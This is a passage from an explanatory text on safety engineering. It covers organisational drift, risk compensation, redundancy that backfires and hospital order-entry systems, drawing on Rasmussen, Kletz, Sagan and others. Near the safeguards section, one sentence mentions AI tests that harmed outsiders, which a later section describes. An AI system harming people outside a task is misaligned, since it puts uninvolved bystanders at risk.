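In the precaution model, people become less careful with time. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) explained why they might do so even if they never forgot anything. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as an area with three boundaries. Beyond one boundary the company goes bankrupt, beyond another the staff have more work than they can accept, and beyond the third the work is no longer safe.

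People move around inside this area because conditions vary from day to day and they try different ways of working. Rasmussen compared this to the random motion of molecules in a gas. But two pressures also push work towards the boundary of safe work. Managers seek lower costs, which moves work away from bankruptcy, and staff look for easier methods, which moves it away from overload. The organisation can therefore reach the boundary without anyone choosing to make work more dangerous.

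The people involved often can't see the boundary because well-designed plants have several layers of protection. If somebody neglects one layer, the others still work and nothing happens. Suppose a plant has three independent barriers against an explosion, each run by a different department and each out of order on 5 per cent of days. All three are out of order on one day in 8,000. Under the same pressure to save money, each department then lets its barrier deteriorate until it is out of order on 20 per cent of days, and all three are out of order on one day in 125. Each department can see from its own records that its barrier is out of order four times as often, but not that the plant is 64 times more likely to have no protection on a given day.

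Rasmussen's main example was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 after sailing with its bow doors open, killing 193 people. He traced the accident to decisions in several parts of the shipping business. Added equipment, overloaded lorries and too many passengers had reduced the ship's stability. Managers had put the crew under time pressure and moved the ship to Zeebrugge, where the berth was unlike the one at Calais and required a different way of docking. Each decision saved time or money for the part of the business that made it, but nobody involved could see how the decisions combined.

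He thought the same of the disasters at Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl, and concluded that if one person's mistake had not set off the accident, somebody else's very likely would have later.

He considered three remedies. Designers can widen the distance between normal work and the boundary, but people will probably adapt and use up the extra room. Managers can run safety campaigns, but these counter the drift only while they continue. The remedy he thought most promising was to show people where the boundary is and let them practise near it. He thought that working close to a known boundary might be safer than requiring a large margin that people gradually erode.

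In 2022, system dynamicists turned Rasmussen's account into equations. Their simulated organisation was under pressure to improve its performance, and in various scenarios it drifted towards the boundary much as he described. So the pressures he listed are enough to produce drift, if they act as he supposed. The simulations do not show how fast real companies drift, or how many do.

Rasmussen's evidence came mostly from accident investigations and court reports, which cover companies that had disasters. Nearly all companies try to save money, but most never have a disaster. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become far safer since the 1960s. Drift is therefore better understood as a pressure that other pressures can overcome than as something that always happens.

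Drift is also hard to see while it is happening. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) discusses this problem for companies that run large software systems. Many of their most useful measurements are shares of a total, such as the share of engineers' time spent on each task. If one share rises, the others must fall, and ordinary methods for detecting anomalies can confuse a harmless shift with growing risk. For instance, they may treat a fall in testing from 40 to 38 per cent of engineers' time like a fall from 4 to 2 per cent, although only the second halves testing's share. The software's structure also keeps changing, so a monitoring system can be out of date before the rare event it was meant to catch occurs.

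### Production pressure at the Westray mine

On 9 May 1992, methane and coal dust exploded in the Westray coal mine in Nova Scotia, Canada, and killed all 26 miners underground. The mine had been open for about a year. *A System Dynamics Analysis of the Westray Mine Disaster* (Cooke, 2001) tries to explain how conditions there had become so bad.

Westray had a "take-or-pay" contract for 275,000 tonnes of coal a year. The customer had to pay for that amount whether or not it needed the coal, but only if the mine could deliver it. Cooke thought this had set off a reinforcing loop. Managers who were behind on their orders cared more about production and less about safety. Conditions got worse and miners took more risks, so the mine had more incidents, such as roof falls. These reduced production, which put the managers even further behind.

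The loss of experienced miners formed another loop. Skilled miners left because the mine was dangerous, and the company replaced them with local people who had little or no relevant experience. By late 1991, only 15 of the 70 miners had certificates to work in a coal mine. Cooke's model also includes balancing loops, in which both managers and miners respond to a high number of incidents by becoming more committed to safety. Whether safety declined depended on which loops were stronger.

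When he ran the model with no incidents, nothing changed. With one incident a week, each removing 1 per cent of the mine's capacity, orders piled up and the managers' commitment to safety fell, but production was back to normal within two years. The incident rate rose and fell for years afterwards, although the underlying conditions stayed the same. Managers who started a safety campaign at the peak would have seen incidents fall and might have credited the campaign.

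Cooke then tried four incidents a week, each reducing capacity by 5 per cent, as he expected had happened at Westray. This time the reinforcing loop dominated, and by the end of the first year the mine had lost two thirds of its capacity and incidents were increasing faster and faster. The managers hired more miners to make up for lost production, so more people would have been underground when the mine exploded.

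Finally, Cooke kept these losses but made the managers' commitment to safety almost independent of production pressure. Incidents stayed under control, though they would have taken about 900 weeks to return to their normal level. He accepted that a mine with such losses would probably have closed long before then, but argued that it could have gone out of business without killing anyone.

An exponent in the model sets how strongly pressure to produce reduces commitment to safety. In a simple power law with an exponent of 0.3, doubling the pressure would reduce commitment by 19 per cent. With 0.01, it would reduce it by less than 1 per cent. Cooke used 0.01 for his "safety first" run. When he tried 0.3, incidents no longer grew without limit but swung between 15 and 50 a week. The model's outcome therefore depends heavily on this exponent, which nobody has measured at Westray or anywhere else.

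The "safety first" result also follows fairly directly from how Cooke built the model. He assumed that production pressure makes managers neglect safety and that this neglect causes incidents, so removing the effect of the pressure must help. He anticipated the objection that this was obvious and replied that it had not been obvious enough to Westray's managers. The simulation is more informative about timing, because it shows how a mine with the same managers and the same contract could recover from small losses but collapse under larger ones.

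### Too many ordinary interruptions

A similar collapse can happen in hours. In *Disaster Dynamics* (2002), Jenny Rudolph and Nelson Repenning modelled it to see whether the number of familiar interruptions alone could cause a disaster. They drew on studies of accidents such as the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets on a runway in Tenerife. Before that collision, the crews and controllers had to deal with diverted flights, a crowded airport, fog and limits on working hours, most of which they had met before.

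The stock in their model is the number of interruptions that people have not yet dealt with. A few interruptions make people more alert and they work faster, but too many cause stress and slow them down. Psychologists have long described performance under stress with a curve that rises and then falls.

A calculation with made-up numbers shows why the curve matters. Suppose a control-room team with *N* interruptions waiting clears *N*(10 − *N*)/2 of them an hour. The team is fastest with five waiting, clearing 12.5 an hour. If eight new ones arrive each hour, the team clears them as fast as they arrive when *N* is 2 or 8. Normally about two are waiting. If a bad quarter of an hour pushes the number up to six, the team speeds up and gets it back down to two. But if the number rises above eight, the team clears fewer than eight an hour, so the backlog grows and slows the team further, turning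 the balancing loop into a reinforcing one.

At 12 arrivals an hour, the two solutions are backlogs of four and six. The team still copes, and its supervisor may see no sign of trouble, but two extra interruptions are now enough to make it collapse, compared with six before. At 13 an hour, no backlog is stable, and the team will fail even without a surge.

A company that raises the workload by half to save money could therefore lose two thirds of its safety margin without any visible effect. Hospitals are a particular concern because they have become more efficient partly by giving up the spare capacity that used to absorb surges in demand. Without that capacity, a minor delay in one department can hold up another at the far end of the building.

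In the example, if the backlog reaches nine, the team can recover by refusing new interruptions for about ten minutes. Somebody needs the authority to refuse them, and must use it before the backlog gets so large that the team can barely work.

### How success weakens oversight

Rasmussen included regulators among the people under pressure, but a company's own staff are easier to model. *The Confidence Trap in Operations Management Practices* (Bhardwaj and Akkermans, 2024) models the relationship between a company that operates dangerous equipment and its regulator.

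Safety can decline after good engineering has made failures rare. A new type of aircraft or chemical plant has many minor failures at first, and engineers learn from these and correct them. As problems become less frequent, the regulator comes to trust the operator and allows it to relax precautions, for example by postponing maintenance. The operator meanwhile gives up some safety to increase production. With so few failures, nobody has much reason to update the industry's safety standards, even as the equipment ages and people use it in new ways.

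According to Bhardwaj and Akkermans, regulators have to cooperate with operators to do their job, but a long run without disasters leads both to cooperate too much. They do not attribute this to corruption or to regulators who have taken the industry's side.

*Model documentation Confidence Trap Resubmission*, a supplement, contains the model's equations. In the model, a disaster occurs when the likelihood of a dangerous event exceeds the operator's capacity to contain it. The main simulation covers ten years. A whistleblower goes public in month 52 but achieves too little to prevent a disaster around month 64. The industry then re-examines its practices and becomes much safer, but this effort dies out after about 30 months and safety begins to erode again.

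The supplement also includes runs in which one number at a time was different:

| Change | Result over ten years |
|---|---|
| None | Disaster around month 64 |
| Safety is perfect at the start | Disaster comes later |
| Normal cooperation falls from 0.5 to 0.3 or less | No disaster |
| Whistleblowers act at a safety gap of 0.56, not 0.72 | No disaster, but six rounds of whistleblowing |
| Lessons from common failures affect industry standards twice as much | No disaster, but only just |

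In the last case, the likelihood of a dangerous event was 0.43 after ten years and the capacity to contain one was 0.45, so the disaster had probably only been delayed.

Bhardwaj and Akkermans wanted to find a level of cooperation that was neither too high nor too low, but in their equations cooperation only reduces the capacity to contain a disaster. At the reference level of trust, lowering normal cooperation from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the target for this capacity from 0.5 to 0.9. The equations leave out the benefits of cooperation, such as an operator telling the regulator about a near miss. The simulation can therefore show only the danger of too much cooperation, so a regulator should not use it to decide how distant to be.

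### Recurring patterns of decline

Marais and Leveson had earlier drawn much the same loop without equations and called it complacency. Close oversight brings the accident rate down until people stop expecting accidents. Oversight then looks expensive and unnecessary, and managers or politicians cut it. The accident rate stays low for some time, which seems to confirm that the cuts were safe. When accidents begin, people may not connect them with cuts made years earlier.

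*A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais, 2005), a doctoral thesis supervised by Leveson, traced many such patterns to a difference in timing. Organisations measure performance over the short term but can observe safety only indirectly and over the long term. A manager who skips an inspection sees the saving this quarter, and any resulting harm may come after the manager has left. The conflict between safety and performance looks much smaller to people who plan further ahead.

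Marais and Leveson hoped that a set of common patterns would help investigators who lacked the time or skill to build a full model. Several of them involve safety measures that backfire:

- **Rewards for few incidents.** A company gives bonuses to workers who report the fewest incidents. The workers stop reporting minor ones, managers think the site has become safer, and they pay less attention to it. Marais and Leveson cite a study of the Californian construction industry that found this effect.
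- **Discipline.** Managers punish mistakes, so staff hide them. When the American aviation authority gave pilots immunity for reporting near-collisions, reports tripled. When it withdrew the immunity, they fell to a sixth.
- **Treating symptoms.** Investigators blame a rudder failure on poor maintenance and rewrite the maintenance procedure. They leave alone the pressure to work faster, which was why the mechanics had done the job badly.
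- **Sinking goals.** A safety programme costs money at once and takes years to work. Managers lose patience and lower its targets or keep moving the deadline. Marais and Leveson suggest tying the targets to an outside standard, so that people notice when somebody changes them.

Managers could easily misread their own records. Reports of near-collisions tripled when pilots had less to fear from reporting them, and a manager who treated each report as a sign of danger would have concluded that flying had become three times as risky.

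The patterns are useful as prompts, but a diagram of loops cannot show which loop is stronger. In the precaution model, for example, the same arrows lead to a 25 per cent rise in severe accidents or to no rise at all, depending on how much of the workers' caution comes from training. An investigator who knows what happened can always pick the pattern that matches. (Sociologists have a related idea, the normalisation of deviance, which a later section covers.)

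### Can a model like this explain anything?

The confidence-trap model has 43 adjustable parameters, and their values were chosen to make it behave like a real case, an Alaska Airlines disaster. A modeller with that many parameters to adjust could reproduce almost any history, so the match with the accident is very weak evidence that the model is right.

System dynamicists know this and have other ways of testing a model. They check that the units on both sides of each equation match. They try extreme conditions, such as a factory with no workers, to see whether the model produces an impossible result. They vary the uncertain numbers to see which affect the conclusion, and they ask whether they have left out an important cause. The hardest test is to predict events the modeller did not use to build the model, and to predict them better than a simpler explanation would.

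Cooke did some of this. In one extreme test, he started the mine with a single miner and no incidents. The managers hired as fast as they could but trained people little, since nothing ever went wrong. They eventually needed 85 miners. With one incident every ten weeks, they trained people properly and needed only 69. Cooke said the model generally behaved as expected. The test also shows that in his model, as in the precaution model, people neglect safety when they have no incidents to remind them, an effect Cooke assumed rather than discovered.

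He relied on the public inquiry and books about the disaster to identify the causes. He added that management students who discussed the case usually named similar causes, but this is not independent support because they were discussing the same disaster. He admitted that many of the relationships had never been tested against data. He also left out the geology. More than 650 people had died in that coal seam before Westray opened, and he acknowledged that perhaps no amount of commitment to safety would have prevented the explosion.

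The sensitivity tests for the confidence trap were more systematic. Each of the 12 most influential numbers was raised and then lowered by 10 per cent, and a disaster still occurred in all 24 runs, so the result does not depend on their exact values. But 10 per cent is a narrow range for numbers that are largely guesses, and reducing normal cooperation by 40 per cent was enough to prevent the disaster. It is also unclear how anyone would measure trust, safety or cooperation at a real airline on the model's scale of 0 to 1.

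The supplement contains no test of the model against an accident it was not set up to match. Cooke did not apply his model to another mine, though he suggested that others could adapt it to the Bhopal and *Challenger* disasters. Rudolph and Repenning developed their theory from existing case studies, so those cases cannot also test it. All three studies show that a chain of plausible steps can lead to disaster without anyone intending it. This is useful because people often assume that a disaster must have had someone to blame or a broken part. But the studies do not show how often this happens, and their numbers are not suitable for use in a safety case.

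A prediction from such a model can still be tested if somebody makes it early enough. Suppose a company has 4.6 minor incidents a year at each of its plants. One analyst thinks incidents keep staff careful, and another thinks training does. Both can build a model that fits the past perfectly. Their predictions differ only for the period after the company installs the device that halves minor incidents. The first analyst expects 2.9 a year in the long run, because staff will become less careful as incidents fall, and the second expects 2.3.

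Because results vary randomly, it would take about 60 plant-years of data to have a good chance of settling the question, for example from 20 similar plants over three years. Counting should start several years after installation, because both models predict the same result on the first day. None of the plants should pay a bonus for a year with few reported incidents, since staff might then stop reporting incidents and make the training model look right.

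## When does a safeguard make outcomes worse?

In the precaution model, a device that halved minor incidents made staff less careful, but the plant still had fewer minor incidents than before. A safeguard increases total harm only if people change their behaviour enough to outweigh the harm it prevents, or if it introduces a danger of its own. Analysts can often calculate how large that change in behaviour must be. It can be a factor of nearly 70 for a well-tested automatic shut-off and a quarter for a modest improvement in a car's brakes.

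People may rely on a safeguard and stop doing the job it was meant to back up. Extra equipment or staff may get in each other's way. People may also feel safer and take more risk, which researchers call risk compensation.

### The tank that overflowed

The best-known story of reliance on a safeguard comes from Trevor Kletz, a safety specialist at the British chemical company ICI. His *Safety Newsletter Number 38* (March 1972) described a storage tank with a *trip*, a device that switched off the feed pump when the liquid rose too high. The operators began to let the trip end every filling while they did something else. Their manager knew, and was proud that the trip was being tested several times a week. After about a year the trip failed and the tank overflowed. Such trips failed about once every 18 months. Kletz pointed out that operators sometimes overfill tanks, but less often than that,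 so the trip had made the plant less safe.

Kletz often told versions of this story. In the one in *Safety devices* (2016), a bulletin from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, an operator filled a tank by hand for many years. After one small overflow, which the operator quickly stopped, investigators recommended a trip, an automatic shutoff. Supervisors then decided that the operator could do other work while the tank filled, and nobody reviewed this change. About two years later the trip failed. With nobody there to stop the pump, more liquid spilled than the first time.

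To see how much difference relying on the trip makes, an analyst needs to know what fraction of the time it is out of order. Kletz showed how to calculate this in the earlier *Safety Newsletter Number 28* (1971). A broken trip looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or needs it. If it breaks once in 18 months and staff test it weekly, each failure lasts half a week on average, so the trip is out of order 0.64 per cent of the time. If the plant needs the trip once a year, a dangerous condition will arise about once in 150 years. If staff test it only once a year, a dangerous condition will arise once in three years.

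The same method works for a made-up tank that an operator fills every day. Without a trip, the operator overflows it once in five years, or once in 1,825 fills. The owner installs a trip that breaks once in two years, and a fitter tests it every month. Each time it breaks, it stays broken for half a month on average, so it is broken 1/48 of the time. If the operator remains as careful as before, the tank will overflow 1/5 × 1/48 = 1/240 times a year, or once in 240 years.

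If the operator relies on the trip to stop every fill, the tank overflows on the first fill after the trip breaks, about once every two years. The monthly tests hardly help, because the next fill nearly always comes before the next test.

Most operators would fall somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the operator misses a fraction *m* of the fills. Each breakdown of the trip can cause only one overflow, because the overflow reveals the fault and somebody repairs it. The trip breaks 0.5 times a year and the tank used to overflow 0.2 times a year, so the trip does net harm if more than 40 per cent of its breakdowns end in an overflow. Depending on when in the month it breaks, between 0 and 30 fills take place before the next test. The probability that the operator misses at least one of them is, on average,

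1 − (1 − e⁻ˣ)/*x*, where *x* = 30.4*m*

This reaches 40 per cent when *x* is about 1.13, so the trip does net harm once the operator misses more than about 1 fill in 27.

| Fills the operator misses | Average time between overflows |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,825, as before the trip | 240 years |
| 1 in 183, ten times as many | 25 years |
| 1 in 27 | 5 years, the same as without a trip |
| 1 in 10 | 3 years |
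| All of them | 2 years |

If the operator missed ten times as many fills as before, the tank would still overflow only a fifth as often as it did without the trip. The operator would have to miss 68 times as many for the trip to make overflows more frequent. Ordinary complacency may not have that large an effect, but sending the operator to another part of the plant does. The damage could increase before the number of overflows does, though, because an unattended pump can run for a long time before anyone notices.

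The owner can tell how much the operator relies on the trip by counting how often it stops the pump. With a careful operator, this should happen about once in five years. At the break-even point, it happens 13 or 14 times a year. At ICI, it happened several times a week, and the manager took this as good news.

Kletz's solution was to accept that the first trip had become the normal control and install a second one to protect the tank when the first failed. If the second trip fails as often as the first and is tested monthly, the tank will overflow once in 96 years. This holds only if nobody comes to rely on the second trip too and the two trips fail independently. International Fire Fighter's *Overfilling tanks* describes a tank whose process engineer said it had an independent alarm and an independent shutdown system. A site check showed that both took their readings from the same gauge.

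The same article describes another case of reliance on a safeguard. Staff had switched a tank's inlet valve to manual control and forgotten to switch it back. When the high-level alarm sounded, the control room operator expected the valve to close by itself and did not act at first. About 2,000 litres of flammable solvent spilled.

But people also overfill tanks when they have no trip to rely on. In 2009, a petrol terminal in Puerto Rico had no high-level alarms or automatic shut-offs on its tanks. Operators checked unreliable gauges every hour and worked out by hand when each tank would be full. One tank overflowed for 26 minutes, and the resulting explosion and fire destroyed 17 tanks and damaged 300 buildings. All of these cases come from accident reports, which leave out the tanks where a trip stopped an overflow and the operator stayed careful. The reports show that reliance on a trip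 can cancel its benefit, but not how often this happens.

### When more engines or guards are worse

In the earlier cooling example, a third pump was nearly useless. Extra components can also do harm.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials and experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could mean less security. He described three ways this could happen: common-mode error, shirking and overcompensation.

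Each added component is another possible source of common-cause failure, also called *common-mode error*. In Sagan's example, a spare aircraft engine can keep the aircraft flying when another stops, but it can also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Suppose an aircraft can fly on any one of its engines, each engine independently stops on one flight in 1,000, and each starts a fatal fire on two flights in a million.

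| Engines | Losses per million flights because all engines stop | Losses per million flights from fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | Almost none | 8 | 8 |

Adding a second engine prevents nearly all the losses. Adding a third prevents one loss per million flights but causes two. A spare does net harm when it is more likely to cause a disaster than to prevent one that the existing components would not have prevented. The safer the system already is, the less risk a spare has to add before it does net harm.

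At a nuclear site, a guard who works for terrorists is the equivalent of the engine fire. Each extra guard slightly increases the chance of hiring one.

*Shirking* means making less effort because you know others are doing the same job. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), the design researcher Donald Norman suspects that it contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which apparently had switches installed upside down. He notes that more than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and argues that fewer reviewers would have been more likely to find the mistake. If each of 100 people had had an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing it, the probability that all of them missed it would have been 0.6 per cent. Their chances were therefore probably not independent, or were close to zero. Shirking could explain this, but so could a mistake in the documents they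 all used.

How much harm shirking does depends on how much each additional guard is assumed to reduce the others' effectiveness. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's illustration, in which a single guard is 75 per cent effective and each additional guard makes every guard 15 percentage points less effective. Bunn instead assumed that each additional guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current value, and also tried 5 per cent. The table shows the resulting probability that at least one guard is effective.

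| Guards | Minus 15 points each | Minus 15 per cent each | Minus 5 per cent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Six guards are useless in Sagan's version but much better than one in Bunn's, although with a 15 per cent reduction the benefit peaks at five. Bunn thinks his version is more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards, and their managers evidently don't believe that a handful is the limit. But he found no public data on how strong the effect is.

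He also described how extra guards might make each other more effective. Guards at some American nuclear plants told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. They might stay and fight if they had enough colleagues to win. A larger force can also make it possible to require two people for every critical task. A traitor who would be a serious problem among five guards facing three attackers may hardly matter among twenty.

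On the other hand, a site that expands its guard force in a hurry may make guards work overtime, shorten their training or check their backgrounds less thoroughly. Bunn cites interviews suggesting that some plants did all of this after 2001. He concludes that Sagan showed that managers need to think carefully about the number of guards, but did not show that more guards would do net harm. He suggests collecting data from the mock attacks that nuclear sites already hold. These data would probably understate shirking, because the guards know when they are being tested.

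*Overcompensation* happens when managers feel more secure and so take on more dangerous work. For example, they might open another nuclear facility, which then needs protecting too.

Navid Ghaffarzadegan put all three of Sagan's ideas into a system dynamics model. In the simulation, managers who see a gap between actual and desired security hire more guards. According to the published version, Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, the results supported two of the three ideas:

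- **Common-mode error** made the policy backfire. Security rose at first, then fell before it reached the target, because more terrorists had got jobs as guards.
- **Shirking** wasted guards but did not make the policy backfire by itself. It made infiltration worse, because managers had to hire more people to get the same protection.
- **Overcompensation** did not make the policy backfire either. But managers kept adding dangerous facilities until even weak terrorists became a threat.

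These results depend heavily on the assumptions. In an earlier conference version, Ghaffarzadegan kept the managers' capacity to supervise guards constant, so each new guard was harder to watch than the last. When he let supervision grow with the guard force, security reached its target. His conclusion about shirking is also less reassuring than it sounds, because in his equations a site with 20 per cent more guards than normal gets only 70 per cent of the usual effort from each, so its total strength falls by 16 per cent. It needs about 73 per cent more guards than normal to regain its original strength. The simulated managers keep hiring, but a real site with a limited budget might stop while it is still weaker than when it started.

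The simulation shows which of Sagan's arguments are internally consistent under particular assumptions, but none of this work measured what happened when a real site hired more guards.

### Do safer cars make drivers more dangerous?

Individuals also overcompensate. A driver with better brakes may drive faster, or make a trip in the snow that would otherwise have seemed too dangerous.

Suppose a device reduces the risk of an accident by 20 per cent for each mile driven. If people drive 10 per cent more as a result, their total risk is 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88 of what it was, a reduction of 12 per cent instead of 20. Driving 25 per cent more cancels the benefit, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1, and driving more than that makes their total risk higher than it was without the device. The same arithmetic applies if they drive the same distance but more dangerously.

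The strongest evidence for risk compensation comes from taxis in Munich. In the 1980s, Aschenbrenner, Biehl and colleagues compared taxis with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver steer while braking hard, with similar taxis that had ordinary brakes. Over several years, the two groups had about the same accident rate. Observers who rode in the taxis without telling the drivers why found that drivers with anti-lock brakes turned more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately. This riskier driving seems to have cancelled the brakes' entire safety benefit, but the accident rate did not rise significantly. Taxi drivers may also be unusual, since they earn more by driving faster and know their cars well.

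In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman concluded that the federal safety standards American cars had had to meet since the late 1960s had not reduced total road deaths. He used earlier data to estimate how many people would have died without the standards. Fewer people died inside cars than he estimated, but more pedestrians did. His conclusion depends on the accuracy of these estimates, and nobody could observe what would have happened without the standards.

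Pedestrian deaths are a useful test of this theory because seat belts don't protect pedestrians directly. If belts make drivers careless, more pedestrians should die. In *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (2003), the economists Alma Cohen and Liran Einav compared American states as they introduced seat belt laws at different times. Wearing belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that belts made drivers more dangerous to other people. There could still be a small effect, but not one large enough to cancel the benefit.

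A made-up example shows why both sides may be partly right. Suppose 80 car occupants and 20 pedestrians die each year. Seat belts reduce an occupant's risk of dying in a crash by 40 per cent, and drivers respond by having 10 per cent more crashes of every kind. Occupant deaths fall to about 53 (80 × 0.6 × 1.1), and pedestrian deaths rise to 22, so total deaths fall from 100 to about 75. The total would rise only if drivers crashed over 47 per cent more often.

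Brakes and seat belts may have produced different results because drivers can feel the effect of better brakes on every trip. The car stops and steers better, and they can use this to arrive sooner. A seat belt does not change how a car handles, and the driver notices its benefit only in a crash. Neither the taxi results nor the seat belt results show how people respond to safeguards in general.

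### Computerised drug orders in children's hospitals

A safeguard can also do harm without making anyone feel safer. Hospitals introduced computerised physician order entry so that doctors would type their orders for drugs and tests instead of writing them by hand. This prevents errors caused by illegible or incomplete prescriptions.

The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced such a system in October 2002. Digital Health's *Increased mortality after drug entry system installed* (2005) reports that the installation took six days. Han, Carcillo and Venkataraman (2005), in *Unexpected increased mortality after implementation of a commercially sold computerized physician order entry system*, compared children who arrived from other hospitals in the 13 months before the change and the five months after it. The death rate rose from 2.80 per cent of 1,394 children to 6.57 per cent of 548.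 That means 36 deaths after the change, when the old rate would have produced about 15. After adjusting for other factors that affect survival, they found that the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high with the new system. (A letter from critics gives 30 deaths before the change, but 2.80 per cent of 1,394 is 39.)

The system may still have done what the hospital bought it to do. According to The Hospitalist's *Code Pink* (2006), another study at the same hospital had found a significant improvement in adverse drug events (injuries caused by drugs). If the hospital had checked only for these injuries, it would have called the project a success.

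Entering orders on the computer took longer than writing them. Doctors had also been able to order urgent drugs while a child was still on the way to the hospital, but now they had to wait until the child had arrived and staff had registered the admission. For a critically ill child, that delay could matter more than a clearer prescription.

A safeguard that greatly reduces the risk to a few children can still increase total deaths if it slightly delays care for every child. Suppose 28 out of 1,000 transferred children die, 3 because of drug errors and 25 because of their illness. If the computer prevents half of the deaths from drug errors, it saves 1.5 lives. But if the delays increase deaths from illness by more than 6 per cent, more children die overall.

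In Seattle, the death rate in a 20-bed children's intensive care unit fell from 4.2 per cent in the 13 months before the system to 3.46 per cent in the 13 months after (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and colleagues, 2006, *Computerized Provider Order Entry Implementation*). The study covered all admissions, about 1,100 a year, so the difference is roughly nine deaths and could easily be chance. However, a rise as steep as Pittsburgh's would have been obvious.

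*Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome of critically ill adult patients* mentions another study of a children's intensive care unit, by Keene and colleagues, which also found no significant change. Keene's study estimated that the odds of dying with the system were 0.71 times the odds before it, but the confidence interval ran from 0.32 to 1.57, so the system could have prevented most of the deaths or increased them by about half.

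At Lucile Packard Children's Hospital at Stanford, deaths fell after the hospital introduced its system. Stanford Medicine (2010) quotes Christopher Longhurst, who led the study, as saying that no hospital had previously shown such a decline. He correctly called the result a statistical correlation. Longhurst's study, like those in Pittsburgh and Seattle, compared the same hospital before and after, so other changes during that time may have contributed.

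The studies disagree partly because they covered different patients over different periods. The Pittsburgh study covered only children transferred in, who were the most likely to suffer from delays on arrival, and only the first five months, when the staff were still learning. The Seattle study averaged over all patients and 13 months, which could have hidden an early problem with transferred children.

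The hospitals also introduced their systems differently. Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006), in *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, asked seven experts to compare the Pittsburgh and Seattle studies. They concluded that the systems' design and implementation differed so much that the studies were almost impossible to compare, and that the results did not contradict each other. In the title of their letter, the critics Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) attributed the rise to "process and policy changes" that the hospital had made along with the computer system. That distinction is probably fair, but a hospital can't install such a system without changing how people work, so patients are affected by both.

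In *Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality* (2006), Joseph Carcillo, one of the Pittsburgh researchers, similarly called for quality control of how hospitals introduce these programs.

In studies of adults, computerised ordering looks much better. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events*, a 2014 review that excluded studies of children, combined six studies and found about half as many preventable injuries from drugs (a risk ratio of 0.47, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.31 to 0.71). Most of the studies in the review were before-and-after comparisons, and fewer injuries from drugs do not necessarily mean fewer deaths. In a study of hospitalised children summarised by PSNet, an American patient safety website, fewer serious medication errors reached the children, but drugs injured as many of them as before.

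### Conditions that make net harm likely

The smaller a safeguard's benefit, the more easily people can cancel it. If a safeguard removes a fraction *s* of the risk, the remaining risk has to increase by *s*/(1 − *s*) to cancel the benefit. That is about 11 per cent for a device that removes a tenth of the risk and 100 per cent for one that removes half. A weak safeguard that people notice, such as slightly better brakes, is therefore more likely to cause net harm than a strong one they hardly notice.

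Managers usually cause the changes in behaviour that are large enough to cancel the benefit of a strong safeguard. Feeling safe may lead an operator to check the gauge less often, whereas a supervisor who assigns the operator other work can stop the checks entirely. Net harm is especially likely when the owner removes the old protection to save labour and the new one can fail unnoticed. The device may then mainly save wages, and the owner should compare the safety of the cheaper plant with that of the old one before calling the device a safety measure.

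A safeguard can also obstruct work that prevents more harm than the safeguard does, as the drug-ordering system may have done in Pittsburgh. The vent at Moerdijk similarly kept liquid out of the flare but trapped gas in the reactor. Staff sometimes bypass safeguards that obstruct them. Norman describes people propping open locked doors with waste baskets and writing down passwords that are too hard to remember. He thinks the most dedicated workers are the most likely to do this, because they want to get the job done, and that training will not solve the problem. A propped-open door may be no worse than a door without a lock, unless managers have stopped posting a guard because they think the door is locked.

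People have more reason to use up a safety margin when they get the benefit and somebody else bears the risk. For example, drivers save time by going faster, while pedestrians share the danger. An owner who counts only injuries to the people using the safeguard will miss the harm to others. A later section describes AI tests that harmed outsiders.

An extra safeguard is more likely to make outcomes worse in a system that already has several good ones. There are few accidents left for it to prevent, so even a small danger it introduces can outweigh its benefit.

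Among the measured cases, a partial or complete offset is more common than a reversal. Seat belts saved lives with no significant sign of compensation, the Munich taxi drivers offset their advantage but did not have significantly more accidents, and only one of the four children's hospitals had a clear rise in deaths. However, these cases are not a random sample. Researchers and journalists are more likely to write about a safeguard that backfires, which would make reversals look more common than they are. But hospitals and companies may never discover a reversal if they measure only what the safeguard was supposed to improve. The Pittsburgh researchers found one because they counted deaths from every cause.

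## How can an organisation pass its safety checks and become less safe?

In any organisation, people decide which harms to count, which warnings to investigate and who may stop the work. A failure probability does not account for these decisions, but a bad decision can make any of the four assumptions false. Sociologists have studied these decisions mostly by reading the records of disasters and, less often, by watching dangerous work that goes well.

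### Perrow's argument that some accidents are unavoidable

Charles Perrow developed *normal accident theory* after the accident at Three Mile Island. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, summarise it before criticising it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Every part, procedure and operator fails sometimes.
2. Some systems are *interactively complex*. Failures in them can combine in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot understand at the time.
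3. Some systems are also *tightly coupled*. A change in one part quickly affects many others, so a small problem spreads.
4. In a system with both properties, some combination of small failures will eventually spread faster than operators can work out what is happening. "Normal" means that such an accident follows from the system's design, not that it happens often.
5. Extra safety devices make the system more complex, so they cannot solve the problem.
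6. If an accident would be catastrophic, people should therefore not build the system.

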